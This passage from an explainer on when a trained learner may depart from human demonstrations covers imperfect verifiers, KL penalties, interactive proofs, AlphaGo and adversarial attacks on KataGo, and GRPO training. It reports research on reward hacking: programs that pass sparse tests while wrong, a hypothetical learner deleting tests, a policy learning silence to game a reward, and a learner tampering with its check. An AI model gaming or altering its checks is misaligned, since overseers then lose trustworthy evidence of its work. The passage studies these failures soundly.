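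Stroebl and colleagues measured the cap on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests are sparse, so they used them as the check, then ran much more thorough tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also truncated every number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Weaker models produced such false positives at higher rates than stronger ones. Some of them could not match the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempt even with unlimited attempts.

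When a learner searches for answers to many questions, the answers accepted later are less reliable, because the learner passes the easy questions early and spends its later attempts on the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Their model treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts right, and 42% as hard, with 13% right. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. The table shows the results of these figures, and its last column gives a score per 100 tasks, adding one point for each right program and subtracting one for each wrong program that the tests accept.

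| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 44.5 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 |

The second attempt is worth making and the third is not, even though attempts carry no penalty, because the mix of tasks still unsolved changes while the tests in this model stay just as reliable. If wrong programs carry a larger penalty, the learner should stop sooner. In the experiments with real models, when the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With larger penalties, the best number can be zero. These models are of GPT-4o's generation or older, so newer ones will have different error rates, but the limit on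 useful attempts applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers.

Something similar happens when a learned verifier guides each step of the search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that this helped two seven-billion-parameter models when they could sample only a few solutions. With more samples, the advantage shrank, and guided search eventually did worse than plain repeated sampling.

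A check with no false positives has no such cap. Stroebl and colleagues put proof checkers in this group. If a proof checker rejects a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the learner can try another proof, so false negatives mainly add computation.

In theory, a learned check can also avoid false positives altogether. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) assumes that a finite list of candidate verifiers includes a perfect one. The procedure discards every candidate that disagrees with the training examples, then accepts reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier always remains, so the combined verifier never accepts faulty reasoning. However, it rejects some valid reasoning until it has seen enough examples, and the bound on how many it needs grows in proportion to the length of the list. For a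 neural network, the list of possible verifiers is astronomically long and may not contain a perfect one.

### Checks that cost too much to repeat

The time a check takes matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the company's most trusted check on a repair is an hour's review by a security specialist. A modest training run might try 16 repairs for each of 1,000 faulty programs. Reviewing them all would take one specialist 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, so this check cannot supply the reward for training.

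The specialist cannot confirm every answer in use either, so she would have to review a sample. If she found no faults in 300 randomly chosen repairs, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of repairs were faulty. It would still know nothing specific about any particular repair she had not reviewed.

A labor-intensive check can still settle a small number of disputes, and an easier check can select them. In the first example, the teacher and the learner disagree on 230 of 1,000 questions, but the learner's answer passes the good check on only 43 of them. An expert who examined those 43 would catch nearly all of the 3.8 wrong answers that passed.

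### Training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Reinforcement learning also searches for answers that pass, and its designers often limit the search by adding a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. The penalty reduces the reward more the further the policy's probabilities move from those of a reference policy. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, which has typically learned by imitation.

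For one question, write π(y) for the probability that the new policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The divergence is the average of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the answers the new policy gives. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β · (divergence of π from π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away.

To find the best policy, imagine shifting a little probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such shift can help, so every answer must offer the same marginal value. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) carries out the calculation with a Lagrange multiplier, and the condition comes to

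r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = the same constant for every y

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory.

With a pass/fail check, the reward is 1 or 0, so training multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of every rejected answer unchanged. If 5% of the reference policy's answers pass, the odds of passing are 1 to 19. With β = 0.2, training multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148, so they become 148 to 19 and the pass rate rises to 89%.

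Training does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose the check accepts four right answers and one wrong one out of every 100 from the reference policy. All five get the same reward, so training raises their probabilities by the same factor. After training, the check accepts about 71 right answers and 18 wrong ones out of every 100. The share that is correct is still 80%, but accepted wrong answers have grown from 1% of the model's output to about 18%.

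That holds for each question separately. Across a mix of easy and hard questions, the share of accepted answers that are correct can fall, for the same reason as in repeated sampling. With the easy and hard tasks from Stroebl and colleagues' model, 84% of accepted programs are correct before training. If training with β = 0.2 reached the ideal policy on every task, 72% would be correct, because the pass rate on hard tasks would rise from 35% to 99% and most accepted programs on those tasks are wrong.

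Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the effect of β depends on how often the reference policy passes. To get 90% of answers to pass, a designer needs β = 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy with its rejected answers removed and the relative odds of the accepted ones unchanged.

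Real models may be unable to represent that ideal. Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, but his policy has to choose the last symbol without access to the first. It can still guarantee a pass by always producing the same symbol. With β = 0.1, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on one sequence, although other policies of the same type would have stayed much closer to the ideal. Dymetman argues that the pressure to pass pushes larger models the same way, but he calls this a qualitative prediction because he has no proof that they must collapse. If a model did collapse onto one accepted answer to a question, its accepted answers to that question would be all correct or all wrong.

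### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

The penalty may not make up for a weak check. Staying close to a teacher who would never do something terrible should keep a learner from doing it too, but the penalty usually measures the distance to a model that imitates the teacher. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can undo the protection.

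Suppose the company's programmers would never delete a test to make a program pass. An imitator trained on a limited number of their repairs has too little data to rule out deletion, so it gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. A learner that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, because the penalty measures divergence from the imitator. But its divergence from the programmers is infinite, because it sometimes deletes a test, which they do with probability zero.

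The main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never met. For example, the imitator might have two hypotheses about the programmers. One is that they always make small, careful repairs. The other is that they do so until the company adopts a new programming language, and after that do whatever earns the most reward. Everything they have done so far fits both equally well. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives the second hypothesis less weight because it takes longer to describe, but no record from before the change can lower its weight further relative to the first. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

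A learner can exploit that millionth by switching to seeking reward when the new language arrives. Its total divergence from the imitator is then at most about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural-logarithm units of the penalty, however long it continues afterwards. The theorem's bound depends on how simply someone could describe the reward and the new event, not on how safely the programmers behave. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

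The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and that no computer can carry out, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real system behaves similarly. Mixtral, a language model from 2023, played a student in a conversation. A second policy played the teacher, and a separate program rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the teacher policy's total divergence from Mixtral in a conversation to either 10 or 20 units.

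The policy, which played the teacher, learned to stay silent. Its silence tended to get silent replies, which the program scored as neutral, and half marks on every turn were better than the policy could reliably get by talking. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the imitator also predicted silence. Ten units of divergence correspond to behaviour that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave like this even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose plain Mixtral over the 20-unit policy 89% of the time.

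They say that the experiment does not confirm the theorem directly. The policy chose silence because of a quirk in the reward, and the systems were too weak for the catastrophic version of the argument. The experiment does show a policy finding simple, unhuman behaviour within a fairly tight limit. The argument also assumes that people do not want the behaviour that earns the highest reward. If the check captured everything people cared about, a learner that maximised the reward would do no harm.

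Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator stops and asks a human for help. If one of the hypotheses is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real teacher. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

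Even a penalty that perfectly measured the distance to the actual programmers would block n(n + 1)/2 as firmly as it blocks deleting the tests, if no programmer would ever write that formula. This is because divergence measures how unusual an answer is for the teacher, not how good it is. Cohen and colleagues accept that such a constraint could limit how far a system surpasses people. To allow the formula while blocking the deletion, the company needs a check that can distinguish them.

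### A good average and a proof for each answer

The first calculation used only average rates. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) ask in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* what it would take to trust one particular answer. Their example is Bob, who is studying for an algebra exam and gets the answer 42 from a language model. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that is an average, and his question may be among the other 10%.

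They propose that the model prove each answer to a verifier through an interactive proof, as in the game with the two networks. A person writes the verifier for a specific task and proves that it is complete and sound. Completeness means that for every question, there is some way to get the verifier to accept the right answer. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer to any question with probability above a small number s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a full description of the verifier.

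A model's verifiability is then the probability that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier. If this is at least v, the model answers at least a fraction v − s of the questions correctly. A model that proves 95% of its answers to a verifier with s = 1% is right at least 94% of the time, and nobody needs an answer key to establish this. The 95% is an average over questions, so the model may fail to prove some answers, but the limit on the verifier accepting a wrong answer holds for every question, including Bob's.

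Soundness limits a check's error on every wrong answer, including the worst one that anyone could find. Unit tests offer no comparable guarantee. When someone reports that a test suite accepts 2% of wrong programs, the figure describes only the wrong programs in their sample, and a learner can search for others.

The chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how often the model is right as well as on the soundness error s, so it is not generally 1 − s. If a model gives only wrong answers, every answer the verifier accepts from it is wrong. The break-even rule still applies. In the first example, a verifier with perfect completeness and s = 2% has a ratio of at least 50, so an answer that passes is right at least 91% of the time. Repeated attempts still raise the chance that a wrong answer passes, and at s = 2% a prover that can start again 100 times has up to an 87% chance of getting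 one through.

The remedy is to make s extremely small, which interactive proofs allow because the verifier can repeat its questions with fresh random choices. If each attempt has to pass 20 rounds of the network game, the chance that even one of a hundred attempts at a false claim succeeds is less than one in 10,000, and the teacher's better record hardly matters. Rerunning the same unit tests on the same program does not reduce s, because the result is the same every time.

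The guarantee requires a precise definition of the right answer and a proof that the verifier matches it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. The guarantee therefore does not cover a tired reviewer who skips a step.

### Conditions for a justified override

All these results rest on assumptions, such as what counts as right and whether the learner can interfere with the check. Someone has to establish these before a company lets a learner act on its own answer. Five conditions seem necessary. None is itself a theorem, although we can learn a good deal about one of them from the mathematics, and something about two others.

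A check can outweigh the teacher only if the teacher accepts its criterion. If the programmers agree that a repair is good when it returns the right sum, a pass gives them a reason, by their own standard, to prefer the formula to what they wrote. But they may also want a repair that a colleague can review in ten seconds, and a pass doesn't settle the disagreement then, because the tests don't measure ease of review. The people who will have to work with the repair are in the best position to judge what it is for.

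The learner must be unable to alter the check. Soundness protects a verifier from a prover that knows exactly how it works, but not from one that can edit its code or overwrite its verdict. Amit and colleagues assume that the verifier runs in a trustworthy environment. Engineers can investigate that assumption by examining permissions, software and hardware, and attackers can test it. Most organisations will have to judge from that evidence whether the assumption holds.

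False positives have to stay rare under search. The theorems give the ratio that a check must exceed, the rate at which errors accumulate over independent attempts, and the cap on repeated sampling. If a proof checker's code is correct, logic also guarantees that any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. For unit tests, somebody has to estimate the error rate from data. The estimate should come from answers that a search has already selected for passing, since those are the ones the learner will submit.

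The check has to cover what matters. Cohen and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, when resources are limited, maximising a score that includes only some of the things people value can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. We can't use the theorem to find what a particular test suite has left out. Someone had to think of calling the summing program with n = −3, and there may be other cases that nobody has thought of. Milli and colleagues' advice to lean towards obedience makes most sense when the check may have gaps like these.

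Finally, the check has to run before any harm is done. If the company learns that a repair was wrong only from customers' complaints, the complaints can improve the next version of the model, but they could not have justified installing this one. The acceptable delay depends on how much damage a mistake can do in the meantime, which the break-even rule can take into account. A wrong result wastes a few minutes when a company runs the formula on a copy of its software, but it could do far more damage in a bank's payment system. The less damage a bad override can do, the lower the ratio the check has to reach.

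## Game experiments: programs that outplayed their human examples

Games such as chess and Go naturally meet several of the conditions that justify a learner in departing from human demonstrations. Both players accept the rules as the definition of winning, neither can change them during play, and losing a practice game hurts nobody. But the rules determine only who won, often after hundreds of moves, so a learner has to work out which moves are good from the results of many games.

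The best-documented experiments used Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. People have recorded their games for centuries, so a program has plenty of demonstrations to learn from.

### AlphaGo: imitation followed by self-play

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that combined imitation with learning from results. DeepMind first trained a policy network, a neural network that takes in a board position and gives every possible move a probability. The network learned to predict the human player's move from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted correctly for 57% of positions it had not seen before.

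The network then improved through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. After each game, training made the network's moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. The resulting network won 80% of its games against the version that had only learned to imitate. Both had learned from the same human games, so the difference cannot be due to the human data.

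Next, they used self-play games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The finished program combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The search used the policy network to focus on the more probable moves, and the value network and fast simulated games to evaluate the resulting positions. This program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

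### Move 37

In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in four of five games in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had traditionally avoided such a move so early because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the same move.

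A program that had learned from human moves could still choose this one because its search did not rule out improbable moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule that this kind of search uses to pick the next move to examine. It takes the average result that a move has produced so far and adds a bonus:

bonus ∝ P / (1 + N)

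P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. For example, a typical human move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried 3,999 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with P = 0.0001. A low probability can delay the search from trying a move, but if the results are good once it does, the search will keep returning to that move.

Move 37 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nobody can test the 1 in 10,000 estimate by counting, because the position arose in only one game. AlphaGo also played about a hundred other moves in that game, and the win alone does not establish which moves mattered. Testing move 37 would require many games from the same position, some with the move and some with the best alternative, between players strong enough that later blunders did not decide the result. AlphaGo could also misjudge a position,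 as it did after an unexpected move by Lee in the fourth game, which it lost.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, starting with random weights, so its first games were random too. A single network took in the position and produced move probabilities, p, and a value, v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.

Training repeated three steps. Before each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the current network. It turned the number of times the search had tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and used these to choose its move. When the game ended, the rules gave a result, z, of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program then adjusted the network to reduce

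(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. The improved network guided the next round of searches.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B a probability of 10%. The search looks further ahead and finds that B leads to better positions. Out of 1,600 tries, it chooses B 800 times and A 400 times, so the new targets are 50% for B and 25% for A. Training shifts the network towards these targets, so the next search starts with better probabilities and can explore promising lines more.

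The second term in the formula is the same objective that a company uses to train a model to imitate its programmers. AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, but its demonstrations came from its own search. The first term ties training to the result of the game, which the rules determine. If the network gives a position a value of 0.6 and the program goes on to lose, which is scored as −1, the squared error is 2.56, and training lowers the value. A single result is a noisy signal because it credits every position the winner passed through, including those that followed bad moves. Over 4.9 million games, much of this noise averages out.

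After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48. They then trained a larger version for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives their ratings of the main versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

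| Program | What it learned from | Notable result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human moves, then self-play | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human moves, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Zero's method, with human games and hand-designed inputs added | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |
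| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | – | 3,055 |

The last row shows how much the program relies on looking ahead. Search adds more than 2,000 points, and without it the network is slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

The 100–0 result does not measure the value of dropping human games, because the network's design had also changed. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same self-play games. A newer type of network layer raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

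Silver and colleagues made a better comparison by keeping the design fixed. They trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves in the KGS games. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, and it was better at predicting both human moves and the winners of professional games. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of self-play training and later became much stronger. Ranking the two by how often they agreed with human experts would therefore have put the weaker player first.

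This comparison still does not isolate the effect of the rules. AlphaGo Zero also learned from many more positions, because self-play kept producing new games while the human collection stayed the same size. But the extra games were useful only because the rules determined who won each one. Without those results, nothing outside the program could have corrected its estimates of who was winning.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including common corner sequences, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run diagonally across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Its successor, AlphaZero, used a similar method to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Zhang and colleagues describe it as far surpassing earlier champion chess programs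 such as Stockfish.

### Outplaying the teachers without a check

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on weaker players' games, without any reward for winning. The models outplayed those players by averaging out their mistakes, so they serve as a control.

Suppose three players each choose between two moves, pick the right one 60% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right 64.8% of the time. A model that has learned from many players can get a similar benefit by playing its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues measured this benefit for the model that had learned from players rated up to 1000. Playing its most probable move nearly every time raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, and in some of these the gain was more than five percentage points. These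 seem to be positions where some weak players blunder but most do not.

The estimates depend on Stockfish's judgement, but the models' ratings came from actual games. Voting can also make play worse, because if 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the vote will choose that mistake every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Its training games were less varied than those of the other two models, at least in positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors.

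The same effect may explain part of the first AlphaGo's improvement. A network that learns from wins may play the move it rates highest more consistently, which could help it beat the imitating network even if it learned nothing new about Go. The 80% win rate alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from consistency and how much from new knowledge. Averaging human moves cannot explain AlphaGo Zero's strength, because it trained without human games.

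### Exact answers in chess endings

Computers can calculate the result of perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces. They store the results in an endgame table, which lists every arrangement of those pieces as a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move.

To build the table, a computer starts with the positions that are already checkmate and works backwards. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. The computer repeats these two rules until no more positions change. The remaining positions are draws, because neither player can force a win. The method uses no human games and no estimates. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

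Such tables have corrected expert opinion. From the middle of the 19th century, chess writers believed that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and a knight if the knight's side reached a particular defensive position. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the full table for these pieces. It showed that the bishops generally win, although they may need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. The winning moves are hard to explain in words, and averaging the moves of players who thought the position was a draw would not have produced them.

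The table is much stronger evidence than a win against one opponent, because it shows that every possible defence fails. A chess master who won the ending might have benefited from an opponent's mistake. Anyone who doubts the table's result can repeat the calculation.

The table's answer still depends on the rules used to compute it. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the defender can claim a draw before some of the bishops' wins are complete. The game's governing body allowed extra moves for several such endings for a while, then returned to 50 for all of them. The table can't be used to choose between these rules, because the choice depends on how long people want games to last.

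### What professional players learned from the programs

Go has far too many positions for a table of this kind, so researchers have looked for evidence in how professionals play. If machine moves are good, professionals who study them should make better decisions. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's preferred move. They found that decisions may have improved after superhuman programs arrived, and that the improvement was associated with previously unrecorded moves.

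*Computers and chess masters* summarises two related studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above its old level in less than two years. Younger players improved more. The other study compared professionals who had access to such a program with players serving in the Korean army, who did not, and found no significant improvement among the soldiers.

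The army comparison makes it more likely that the programs caused the change, because other trends in professional Go would have affected both groups. But it does not rule out bias in the scores. A program judged the moves, and the players had been studying programs of the same type. A professional who copied machine moves would score higher even if some of those moves were bad, provided the judging program made the same mistakes.

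Adoption by experts is also weak evidence that a move is good. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win record. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, singled it out as poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. Players may likewise have adopted machine moves because a prestigious source approved of them.

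Studies also disagree about how much the programs changed human play. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human players have chosen the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. Beheim examined 118,348 games played between humans since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. However, he focused on the first two moves of each game, when players usually take points near the corners whatever their style, so his figures would not show a new idea on move 20.

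The result of a match between a human and a program does not depend on a program's evaluation of human moves. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, a leading program that learned by self-play, by two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones already on the board, which is an advantage of about 18 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the second game opened with one of the long corner sequences that programs have introduced since AlphaGo. Shin followed it without error for more than 50 moves and settled a quarter of the board before the main fighting began.

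Three games are too few to measure Shin's strength precisely. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this handicap. A professional commentator attributed Shin's result to a decade of training with AI and thought that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without it. This is plausible, but Shin had also spent months studying KataGo specifically.

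### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

A rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has played. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for opponents that KataGo had not played. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's side of the games as training data. The attacker could also query the KataGo network to predict KataGo's replies. It was trained only to beat KataGo, so it did not need to become good at Go.

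The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. When both players pass, the game ends, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo received no points for areas that still contained a few of the attacker's stones. Human players would usually agree that those stones were lost and remove them. KataGo had been trained under the same rules, so the wins were legitimate, but they are weak evidence of which program played better Go in the ordinary sense.

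After Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, training produced an attacker that wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. Even a fairly weak human player would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses the group. The attacker beat the 2022 version of KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

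The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker loses to amateurs who would have no chance against those professionals. Go players therefore can't always be ranked in a single order of strength. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's trick from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

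KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions that contained such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to win again. In the other, they trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In every row,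 the attacker used some form of the ring trick.

| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
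| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included the newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks take more compute. One attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of its games when the defended program used 512 visits, but an attempt to extend that success to 4,096 visits got no further than a 4% win rate. Defending against any particular attacker also took little compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. The KataGo project released a strong new network in April 2026, and the win rates in the table may not apply to it.

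Because the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which the opponent is a copy of the learner and shares its weaknesses. If the program fails to recognize that a ring is in danger, its copy will not try to capture the ring, so the mistake never leads to a loss. The rules score every game correctly, but training includes only games between the two copies. The check's errors are therefore correlated with the learner's, even though the rules contain no mistake.

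Such a weakness barely changes average results when attacks are rare. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its ordinary games and 2.7% of its games against the attacker. If it faces the attacker in one game out of 1,000, its overall win rate falls only to about 99.8%. Someone choosing between KataGo's advice and a club player's should still follow KataGo in nearly every position, but should listen to the club player about a large ring of stones, and KataGo's own confidence would not help them identify that exception.

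### Partners and rivals

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins exactly when the other loses. In any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option with probability one third will break even on average against anyone. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

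The theoretical reason to trust self-play in Go is that a program trained to an equilibrium would do no worse against any other opponent than against its own copy. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but their attacks show that KataGo has not reached one.

The guarantee does not extend to cooperative games. In Hanabi, a card game, everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. Players share one score and can give each other only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so a good team needs conventions. One team might use a hint about red to mean "play your newest card", while another uses it to mean "discard your oldest". Both conventions can work equally well, and no player on either team gains by changing alone. But if a player from one team joins the other, the new teammates will misread each other's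 hints and may do badly.

Self-play rewards any convention that two copies of a program share, even one that would look strange to a person. Programs trained this way have come close to Hanabi's maximum score of 25 when playing with their own copies, but have scored far lower with human partners or with programs from separate training runs. The scores were correct each time, but a high score in self-play showed only that the program played well with its copy. A person deciding whether to accept it as a partner would need a different test.

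In Diplomacy, seven players compete as the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and each usually needs support from others to make progress. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no single player gains by changing strategy while the other six keep theirs. If two of them switch to a different alliance, the program's strategy may fail even though it was the best reply to their old behaviour.

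Researchers at Meta found that a program trained from scratch by self-play could be extremely strong in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a single copy of such a program did poorly among players with a humanlike style. The researchers got much better results with people by penalizing the program for moving too far from a model of human play, similar to the KL penalty in language-model training. The human games were useful for predicting what the other players would do, even where a different move would have been better if everyone played like the program.

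## Training experiments: language models rewarded for checked answers

An answer key or a test suite can check a whole answer, just as the rules of Go decide the result of a whole game. A Go program that learns by playing against a copy of itself can begin with random moves, because one copy wins every game however badly both play. But a language model that began with random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Experiments with checked rewards therefore start from models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, which makes it hard to tell what the check has added.

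### One round of training

RLVR usually relies on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight repairs for the summing program and two of them pass the tests. One extends the loop, as a programmer would have done, and the other returns n(n + 1)/2. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Both accepted repairs therefore get the same advantage, 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. Each of the other six gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the accepted repairs more probable and the rejected ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

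A success counts for more when it is rare. If only one repair in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven pass, each gets only +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect, so a question is useful only while the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong.

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also encourages any mistaken steps in an accepted answer. As in Go, some of this noise averages out over many attempts.

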